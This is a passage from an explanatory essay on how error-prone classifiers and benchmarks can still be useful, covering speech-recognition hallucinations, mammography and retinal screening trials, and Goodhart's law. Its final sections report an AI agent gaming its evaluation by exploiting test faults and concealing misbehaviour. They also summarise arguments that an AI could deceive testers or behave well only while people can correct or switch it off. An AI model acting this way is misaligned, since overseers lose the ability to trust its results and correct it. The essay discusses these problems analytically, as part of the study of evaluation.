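$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, x)$$

Earlier words help the recogniser when the sound is ambiguous. For example, "four hours" is more likely than "for ours" after "every". But when a recording contains little speech, the recogniser can rely almost entirely on the earlier words and continue with whatever usually comes next. The result is fluent text that nobody spoke, which researchers call a hallucination.

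One WildASR recording stopped after the words "so Putin took the". A recogniser added sixteen more words, ending with "he could handle whatever we threw at him". Another system responded to a recording of "Yeah" with an apology for being unable to listen to audio files.

The first of these mistakes gives that recording a WER of 16/4, or 400%. In a test with 10,000 reference words, it adds only 0.16 percentage points to the average WER, the same as sixteen harmless slips like "each" for "every", so the average doesn't show a difference that a user would notice.

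Tay and colleagues measured such errors directly with a hallucination error rate, which is how often a transcript contains meaning that the speaker did not express. They tested remarks of fewer than six words, and recordings that they had cut off in the middle of a sentence or word.

| System (English) | Short remarks: WER | Short remarks: hallucination rate | Cut-off recordings: WER | Cut-off recordings: hallucination rate |
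|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 27.3% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 35.4% | 15.3% | 10.5% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe V1 | 57.2% | 38.5% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Nova 2 | 43.2% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7% | 23.3% | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 39.8% | 21.4% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 12.4% |

A system with a higher error rate does not always hallucinate more often. On short English remarks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest word error rate but hallucinated less often than three other systems. On short Japanese remarks, Whisper had a character error rate of 154.1% but a hallucination rate of 9.4%. On sentences that mixed Chinese with English, Nova 2 had an error rate of 33.7% but a hallucination rate of 68.4%.

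These rates come from recordings the team chose as likely to cause trouble, so they are not estimates for ordinary dictation. But short remarks are common in conversation, and a voice assistant often receives half a sentence because the connection drops or the software stops listening too early. If someone says "delete" and the recogniser writes "delete all", an assistant that acts on the transcript may destroy files.

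Long stretches without speech are another known cause of invented text, and Tay and colleagues cite the 2024 study *Careless Whisper* for this link. They therefore inserted noise between stretches of talk, which raised the average error rate on English conversation to 87.6%. On Japanese and Korean conversation, it raised the error rate to about 140%, which is possible only if the recognisers wrote many characters that nobody had spoken.

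Readers can see that a garbled word is an error, but invented text is harder to spot because it is usually grammatical and often fits the subject. In one of Tay and colleagues' examples, the transcript has "no I can't" where the speaker said "no I can", and a reader would have to check the recording to find the error.

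## How error-prone classifiers are made useful

Two recognisers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm, as in the morphine dose example. To judge whether a product is useful, a buyer therefore also needs to know how much harm each kind of error does, how often it occurs and what people would do without the product.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Take a test for a disease that a share $\pi$ of the people tested have. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity $t$ is the share of healthy people it clears. A missed case costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_a$. Running the test costs $h$ per person, including the time of anyone who checks the results. The expected cost per person is then

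$$C = \pi(1-s)\,c_m + (1-\pi)(1-t)\,c_a + h$$

The test is useful if $C$ is lower than the same sum for the alternative, which may be a doctor, another program or no test.

Accuracy is especially misleading for rare diseases. In breast screening, about 0.8% of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) come from women with cancer, so a program that cleared everyone would be 99.2% accurate but miss every cancer. Benchmarks often hide this problem because they contain a larger share of ill people than the screened population. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* reports that in several studies of one program, 25 to 42% of the women had cancer. Suppose a program flags 58.6% of cancers and 2.2% of women without cancer. If 30% of the women have cancer, 92% of its alarms are correct, but at the 0.8% rate seen in screening, only about 18% are correct.

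Those two rates come from a real screening program. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested the commercial software Transpara on 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. Medical registers showed which women had cancer at the time or developed it within two years. Transpara scores each examination from 0 to 10, and the study tried two thresholds for raising an alarm. At the lower threshold, the software found as many cancers as the first of the two radiologists who had read each mammogram. At the higher one, it raised about as many false alarms as that radiologist.

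| Who reads the mammograms | Cancers found, of 2,041 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 1,301 | about 5,700 |
| Software, threshold 9.57 | 1,301 | about 9,000 |
| Software, threshold 9.71 | 1,197 | about 5,700 |
| Two radiologists, and a third if they disagree | 1,509 | about 5,400 |

On its own, the software was worse than one radiologist at both thresholds, and much worse than the normal procedure. At the lower threshold it found 104 more cancers than at the higher one, but raised about 32 extra false alarms for each. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing a cancer is more than about 32 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

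If a classifier gives a reliable probability $p$ that a person is ill, the rule is simple. Clearing the person has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$ and flagging them costs $(1-p)\,c_a$, so the test should flag everyone for whom

$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_m}$$

If a miss is 32 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/33, or about 3%. A threshold of 50% is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

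### Containing the errors

Designers can reduce the expected harm from a classifier's errors without improving the classifier. One way is to control its inputs. A factory can use the same camera and lighting for every item on a conveyor belt, and a screening programme can buy only one type of X-ray machine. A product can also pass inputs it can't handle to people instead of classifying them.

Another way to make a classifier useful is to train it on data from the place where it will be used. Newer network designs often bring little improvement on practical tasks, so money may be better spent on labelling local pictures. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested local training on photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening is meant to find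 patients who need a specialist. Mardhani took a network that others had trained on retinal photographs, left it unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on its output. A classifier trained on one public collection, APTOS, found 98% of the cases that needed referral there, but only 27% in another collection, DDR. Two classifiers trained on DDR pictures found 78% and 85% of the DDR cases. The APTOS classifier was of a different type, which may explain part of the difference.

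Moving the threshold can eliminate one kind of error, but it increases the other kind. At a threshold of 3%, one of the DDR classifiers missed no cases but referred 928 of the 1,034 pictures that needed no referral.

Sending only the doubtful cases to people is often cheaper. Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, usually the probability they assign to the chosen class. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 items, and the 2,000 items with the lowest confidence contain 700 of them. If people check those 2,000 items and correct the errors, 300 errors remain among the 8,000 automatic decisions, an error rate of 3.75% instead of 10%.

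The lower error rate depends on how well confidence predicts errors. If people checked 2,000 items at random, they would find about 200 errors, and 10% of the other 8,000 decisions would still be wrong. Checking the 2,000 doubtful items catches 700 errors, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 2.9 times as much as a check. If people miss a tenth of the errors they are shown, 370 errors remain in total.

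Finally, someone has to notice when the classifier gets worse, and users will already have received wrong answers by then. If the error rate among the automatic decisions rose from 3.75% to 5%, people would have to check about 2,000 of those decisions, chosen at random, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that monitoring detected a slight change in the relation between inputs and correct answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

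A software update can also change how a product behaves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program. The old version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. A hospital that keeps its old threshold after such an update may have different error rates, so it should measure them again.

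### Confident mistakes

Referring uncertain cases to people fails if the classifier is confident when it is wrong. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain this geometrically. One network they studied describes each picture by 768 numbers and calculates its confidence from them. Because confidence is a single number, a small change to the 768 numbers affects it in only one direction for any given picture. The picture can be unusual in any of the other 767 directions without lowering the confidence.

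Shin and Kim therefore added a second signal. They removed the main patterns of variation, which largely reflect differences between classes, from the 768 numbers. They then measured the distance between what remained and the corresponding remainders for correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class. Combining this distance with confidence gave an equal or better ranking of right and wrong answers in 382 of 385 tests with distorted or unfamiliar pictures.

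The gains were small, however. For the 768-number network, the chance that a random correct answer ranked above a random wrong one rose from 85.4% to 85.5%, and for a weaker network from 83.2% to 84.1%. The method also cannot detect an error when the network represents a picture as a typical member of the wrong class.

Larger changes in the data can make confidence almost useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks on satellite images with artificial clouds, blur and sensor noise added. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Errors are unavoidable when cloud completely covers an image, but a useful confidence score would have fallen along with accuracy. Almost all the networks became overconfident instead. As the distortions grew stronger, the benefit of setting aside the least confident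 10% of answers shrank to zero.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier's confidence, divides its raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled examples. Lehmann and colleagues chose the number using clear images, since a developer would not have the distorted images in advance. For networks first trained on satellite or aerial images, scaling did not reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy under medium cloud, which was 40.0 percentage points before scaling and 40.3 after. Picking the network with the smallest gap on clear images didn't help either, because the networks' ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). The distortions were artificial, and the team trained only a final classifier on top of each network, so fully retrained networks might behave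 differently.

The retinal photographs show how this can affect a referral system. On APTOS, the classifier missed only three cases, and sending the most uncertain 20% of pictures to people left no missed cases among the rest. On DDR, the same classifier missed 616 cases, and referring 20% of the pictures left 519. The referred pictures thus contained 97 of the missed cases, fewer than the 123 or so expected in a random 20%. Another measure of uncertainty left 478, which is slightly better than chance.

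A clinic could have discovered the problem by testing the classifier on 50 known cases before using it on patients. If the cases came from DDR, the classifier would have found about 14 of them, instead of the 49 expected from its results on APTOS. A test this small can't measure an error rate precisely, but it can reveal a failure this large.

### Mammography in Sweden

The best evidence that a flawed classifier can be useful comes from a randomised trial called MASAI. It tested the same version of Transpara that did worse than one radiologist in Denmark. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software randomly assigned women to this procedure or to one with AI support.

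In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how the second procedure worked. The Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. They could take difficult cases to a meeting with a colleague. Any examination the software failed to process went through the normal procedure.

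If a tenth of the examinations need two readings and the rest need one, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction among the first 80,000 women was 44.3%. Radiologists using the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the control group, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

More detected cancers do not prove that screening got better, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

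| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading. They observed 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial (82 interval cancers against 93), but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

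The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. The European panel thinks the extra detections are a genuine benefit, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would show how many of them needed treatment.

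A simulation by Elhakim and colleagues helps to explain how a program that performs worse than a radiologist can still be useful alongside radiologists. They replaced the first radiologist with the software, set to the higher threshold, and kept the second radiologist and the third, who settles disagreements. This procedure found 1,522 cancers, compared with 1,509 for radiologists alone, with about as many false alarms. The software missed many cancers that the first radiologist found, but it flagged 109 of the 562 later interval cancers, compared with the radiologist's 39. Because the software and the radiologists made different mistakes, they could compensate for some of each other's errors. They also disagreed more often than two radiologists did, so 4.0% of examinations went to a third reading instead of 2.9%. The team had to simulate some of these third readings.

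MASAI tested all the safeguards together, so it's unclear which of them mattered most. An outside radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) lists other limits: the trial took place in one country, with one program, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it collected no data on ethnicity. A full economic analysis was still under way when the results came out, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

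Software can also refer patients to a better test. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, it picked out women with a high risk of cancer among those whose mammograms looked normal. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than one-fifth as common among the high-risk women who received an additional MRI scan. Because this comparison includes the benefit of the scan, it shows that the software picked women for whom MRI was worthwhile, but not that it read mammograms accurately.

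### Eye screening in Thailand

Before Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy reached Thai clinics, it was tested on stored photographs from the national screening programme. It found about 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders found about 74%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then examined its use in eleven clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor in quality to grade. Nurses often had to take the pictures in rooms they could not darken, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

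Refusing poor photographs is a sensible safeguard, since the stored-photograph test covered only pictures good enough to grade. But patients whose photographs were refused were sent to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy, and some would have had to travel far and take time off work. The software's accuracy on good photographs did not reflect this burden.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger study of 7,651 patients in nine Thai clinics. The software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who looked at the same photographs, and raised about as many false alarms as they did. The specialists reviewed the software's results as a safeguard. Nearly a third of the patients were referred to a specialist because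 of suspected disease, poor photographs or poor eyesight. The classifier worked well in real clinics, but a health service would still need enough specialists to see everyone referred.

### Animals in camera-trap pictures

Ecologists' motion-triggered cameras can take millions of pictures, many of them just of waving grass. Without software, volunteers have to look at each one. Errors also do less harm here than in medicine, because labelling a single zebra as a wildebeest hardly changes a population estimate.

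Willi, Pitman and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying animal species in camera trap images using deep learning and citizen science*, trained networks for several wildlife projects. The networks identified the right species in 89 to 93% of test pictures. The team then used a network in a live project on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify pictures. Combining its classifications with the volunteers' reduced human effort by 43% without lowering overall accuracy. The volunteers were the main safeguard against errors at new camera locations, where the network's accuracy could have fallen, as it did for the wildlife networks discussed earlier.

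Sightings of rare animals need stricter checks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures show a leopard, and a network finds 90 of them but also reports a leopard in 0.5% of the other pictures. That adds about 500 false sightings, more than five for each real one. A researcher can check the roughly 590 reports by hand in an afternoon, far less work than looking through all 100,000 pictures, but must accept the ten missed leopards or search for them separately.

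### Failed products, trusting checkers and other people's costs

Examples like these may be unrepresentative, because successful products are easier to find than failed ones. Companies rarely publish studies of products they have withdrawn. Mammography provides one documented failure: the older computer-aided detection software that hospitals used for about two decades before programs like Transpara. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* reports that the older software led to more recalls and improved cancer detection too little, which limited its use.

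Advance registration, which MASAI had, partly protects a trial against this bias because the researchers must name the main outcome before they know the result. But such trials are uncommon. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious spots for a doctor. The three deployments therefore show that flawed classifiers can be useful under certain conditions, but not how many products meet those conditions.

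Another objection is that people who check a machine's answers may trust it too much. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* discusses this danger for radiologists who read breast images with AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

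In the example with 2,000 referred items, a checker who accepted half of the 700 wrong answers would leave 350 errors. With the 300 errors nobody looked at, the total would be 650, more than twice as many as planned. Checkers also need the right material, such as the recording when they proofread a transcript.

MASAI's rules addressed over-reliance by having radiologists look at the images before they saw the marks and by letting only experienced ones read alone. The radiologists knew the risk score from the start, though, so a low score could still have made them less careful. The trial's results already include any harm from this, which is a strong reason to test people and software together. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and radiologists who work with such software for ten years may lose skills they still had in 2022.

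The costs of errors may also fall on people who had no say in buying the product. Suppose a missed cancer costs 32 times as much as a false alarm, but the hospital bears only a quarter of that cost, while patients and other hospitals bear the rest. Even with a better classifier, the hospital would save money by raising its threshold from 3% to 1/(1 + 8), or 11%, and more women would go home with an undetected tumour.

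Outside limits can help make an error-prone classifier useful. Besides the limit on interval cancers, MASAI's researchers set a minimum of three detected cancers per 1,000 women for the first safety analysis, so the trial could not succeed through cheaper reading alone. For the Thai software, a similar limit would have to cover the share of patients sent to a specialist only because of a poor photograph, since patients pay for the journey.

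## When an imperfect metric can be relied on

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients before buying it, but researchers choosing among hundreds of models usually have only benchmark scores, all of which contain some error. How much the error matters depends on what kind it is and whether anyone benefits from making it larger.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose that each model has a true quality $q$. Across models, quality averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The benchmark adds a random error $e$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the score is

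$$s = q + e$$

If quality and error both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the expected quality of a model with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{1^2}{1^2+0.5^2}\,s = 0.8\,s$$

A model that scores 3 therefore has an expected quality of 2.4. The score is too high because top scores tend to reflect luck as well as quality. The ranking is still correct on average, since a model that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1.6. In about 90% of such pairs, the model with the higher score is better. With scores of 3.0 and 2.9, this falls to 55%, so a small lead is only weak evidence that a model is better.

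*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in AI, calls this the easiest kind of error to deal with. Anyone who knows the two standard deviations can calculate the correction.

The correction assumes a bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a measure ever higher depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the scoring software fails on one model in a thousand and gives it a 10, whatever its quality. The table shows what someone who always picks the highest-scoring model can expect.

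| Models compared | Expected quality of the winner, random error only | Expected quality of the winner, with faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

When the error is only random, a longer search always finds a better model. With the faulty software, comparing 1,000 models gives a worse result than comparing ten, and the model chosen from 10,000 is no better on average than one picked at random. ImageNet accuracy is close to the harmless, random-error case because it averages over 50,000 pictures, so chance rarely shifts it by more than half a percentage point.

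### Raising the score without raising quality

Random error favours nobody in particular, but people who build models can also learn what earns points on a test. Let $g$ be the points a model gains in this way without getting any better at the task:

$$s = q + g + e$$

The next table leaves out the random error and compares three models.

| Model | Quality | Score if every model gains 0.6 | Score if the gains differ |
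|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 (gain of 0.1) |
| B | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 (gain of 0.4) |
| C | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 (gain of 1.3) |

A benchmark flaw that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking correct, but one that raises some scores more than others can put the worst model first. Wrong labels in ImageNet likewise distort the ranking only if some networks reproduce them more often than others.

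Competition gives builders a reason to increase $g$. Suppose a week of improving the model adds 0.05 to both its quality and its score, while a week of tuning to the test adds 0.1 to the score alone. A team whose funding depends on its score will tune for ten weeks and gain one point without improving its model.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

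The regressional form comes from the random error $e$ in the first example. With any inexact measure, selecting for a high score also selects for luck.

In the extremal form, selection pushes the measure into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. ImageNet has such a limit too. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a network that always named the right object would score at most 88%, and a network could score higher only by reproducing wrong labels. A rise from 60% to 70% is therefore much better evidence of progress than a rise from 88% to 95%.

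The causal form arises when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who drills students in test-taking raises their marks on two related tests, but each mark then predicts the other less well. In image recognition, Fang and colleagues found a kind of augmentation that raised networks' ImageNet scores but did not help on practical tasks.

The adversarial form involves other people or systems with their own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The coin-flip attack on a leaderboard is an example from machine learning.

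*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional form does not seem to be what Goodhart meant. The second objection matters for benchmarks because random error alone leaves a high score as the best available guide to quality. Someone who cites Goodhart's law against a benchmark therefore still has to show that competitors can raise their scores by unequal amounts, or that scores have reached a range where they mean something else.

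### Why ImageNet's rankings held

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that models exploit quirks in the data. He thinks benchmarks worked anyway, because the ranking of models carries over to new data even when accuracy does not, as the rebuilt test sets and ImageNot showed. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

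More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, and researchers often tried out designs on it before training them on ImageNet. Relying on so little data was less risky than it might seem, because popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets.

Statisticians had advised researchers to keep test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The way researchers used ImageNet seems to have protected its rankings better than the theory did. They trained nearly all the competing networks on the same pictures, so none of these had an advantage from training data that better matched the test. They competed on a single task with a single score. Many probably kept a change only when it clearly beat the previous best, which limited how much they could benefit from luck. Other researchers could collect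 new pictures and check whether the rankings held. During the test, a network could only output labels, so it could not interfere with the scoring.

Companies trained their speech recognisers on different and mostly secret recordings, so speech recognition met fewer of these conditions, and its rankings carried over less well.

### What a score means needs a separate argument

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score by itself measures only how well a model does on one dataset and one precisely defined problem. They compare benchmarks with psychological tests. An IQ test yields a number of correct answers, and a psychologist who treats that number as a measure of intelligence has to explain how the two are related. In the same way, a conclusion from ImageNet accuracy about anything beyond ImageNet's own pictures and labels needs further assumptions.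 They write this as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for the extra assumptions, and $I$ for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The scores and assumptions together must imply the conclusion. Construct validity is the question of whether such assumptions hold.

Their procedure has four steps, which a clinic could use before buying software to read photographs of the retina. The clinic would first state its conclusion exactly, for instance that the network with the best ImageNet score will also be the best on its own photographs. Next, it would list what must be true for that conclusion to hold, such as that the same network designs do well on both kinds of picture. It would then look for evidence, and find that the rank correlation for retina photographs was only 0.30. Finally, it would narrow its conclusion to fit the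 evidence, saying only that a network with a better ImageNet score is somewhat more likely to be the better choice.

The assumptions that matter depend on who uses the score. An engineer may use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting, to find better methods. A government that uses it to choose a forecasting model needs to know that better scores lead to better decisions. A model could have the smallest average error and still fail to predict a storm that would have led the government to evacuate a town.

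Conclusions drawn from low scores also need an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and all their models did poorly. Some wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that one would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too few examples or missing information about the families.

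Their argument also applies to Hardt's rankings. The claim that network A is a better design than network B is about more than ImageNet, so it needs evidence from other data. ImageNot provides some evidence for pictures from the web, but the six practical tasks show that the rankings do not hold for every other kind of picture.

### What changed with language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and can then attempt almost any task described to it. Companies compare these models on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Hardt points out that two conditions that helped ImageNet no longer hold.

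The first change is that nobody outside the company knows what a model trained on. If its training text contained many questions like those in MMLU, or the questions themselves, it has an advantage over a model trained on few of them. Hardt compares the two models to students, one of whom crammed harder for the exam. In the formula above, $g$ differs between models by an unknown amount.

His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice questions before the test. Suppose model A answers 70% of the questions correctly and model B 74%, but after the same practice A gets 78% and B 76%. B's original lead then probably came from better preparation. This comparison is fairer, but it requires training the models, which companies often do not let outsiders do. It also shows how good the models could become with practice, whereas a customer may want to know how good they are as sold.

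The second change is that many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores from each task, and others combine only the rankings. For the second type, the paper applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always meet all of the following conditions:

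- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task decides the overall ranking alone.

Averaging the models' ranks violates the second condition. In the example below, a benchmark's makers first compare only models A and B on three tasks, then add two weaker models, C and D.

| | A (two models) | B (two models) | A (four models) | B (four models) | C | D |
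|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on task 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank on task 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank on task 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

A leads at first. After the makers add C and D, B leads, although A and B have not changed and C and D are both worse overall than A and B. C and D are better than A on the third task, so A falls to fourth place there.

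Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. *BenchBench* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that such changes include adding weak models or altering the scoring in ways that should make no difference. If every task ranked the models the same way, the overall ranking would be stable, but one task would be enough. People add varied tasks to measure varied abilities, and that makes a single ranking less meaningful.

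*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for a way around Arrow's theorem, which covers every possible set of rankings. Rankings from real tasks may be more regular. In MMLU results, the paper finds a single-peaked pattern, which means the models can be lined up so that, on each task, one model ranks highest and the models on either side rank lower the further they are from it. Some voting methods avoid Arrow's contradiction when rankings have this pattern.

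An election can also be manipulated. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on benchmark data as a form of bribery, in which a company chooses the datasets to train on so that its model comes first overall. In the example with four models, A's makers would need to train it on only one dataset. If A then came second on the third task, its average rank would be 1.33 and it would lead again.

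### Tests that a model can tamper with

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions has no more influence on the scoring than an ImageNet network had. But companies now also build language models into agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by running programs and editing files. An agent can sometimes get a high score by interfering with the test.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then finds the horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

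METR says a model cheats when it exploits faults in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
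| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of the three rules solves the problem. A model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

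The order of models changes too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. Hardt defended ImageNet on the grounds that rankings stay the same even when scores change, but here the ranking also depends on the scoring rule.

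METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on results from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is the kind of argument that Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for, though part of it rests on information from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

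### Why safety is harder to measure than product quality

In his 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who has long written about AI risk, uses speech recognition as an example of something easy to test. A company can find out how reliably a program turns speech into text before building it into a product such as Siri. He compares this with car makers, who crash test cars and let people drive new models where there is little traffic. The tests are imperfect, but most problems show up while little is at stake, and makers can usually correct the rest with a recall.

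Karnofsky uses "AI safety" to mean making sure that AI systems behave as their designers intend and do not develop dangerous aims of their own. He gives four reasons why good results might be misleading.

He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he seemed clean. If a new training method reduces the number of deceptive acts that testers notice, the system may have become either more honest or better at deceiving them.

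King Lear asked his daughters how much they loved him while he still had a kingdom to give away, and learned what two of them really thought of him only after he had given it up. An AI system might likewise behave well while people can correct it or switch it off, and differently once they can't. Testers have no safe way to create a situation in which people have lost that control.

Karnofsky compares experiments on weak AI systems to medical research that uses only mice, because the results may not apply to more capable systems. He thinks that if AI systems ever become far more capable than people, preparing for them could be like preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. He is not confident either way about whether AI systems will become that capable.

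The problem with the mice has shrunk since he wrote the essay, when he knew of few systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors. METR now reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, so researchers can study at least some forms of deception directly.

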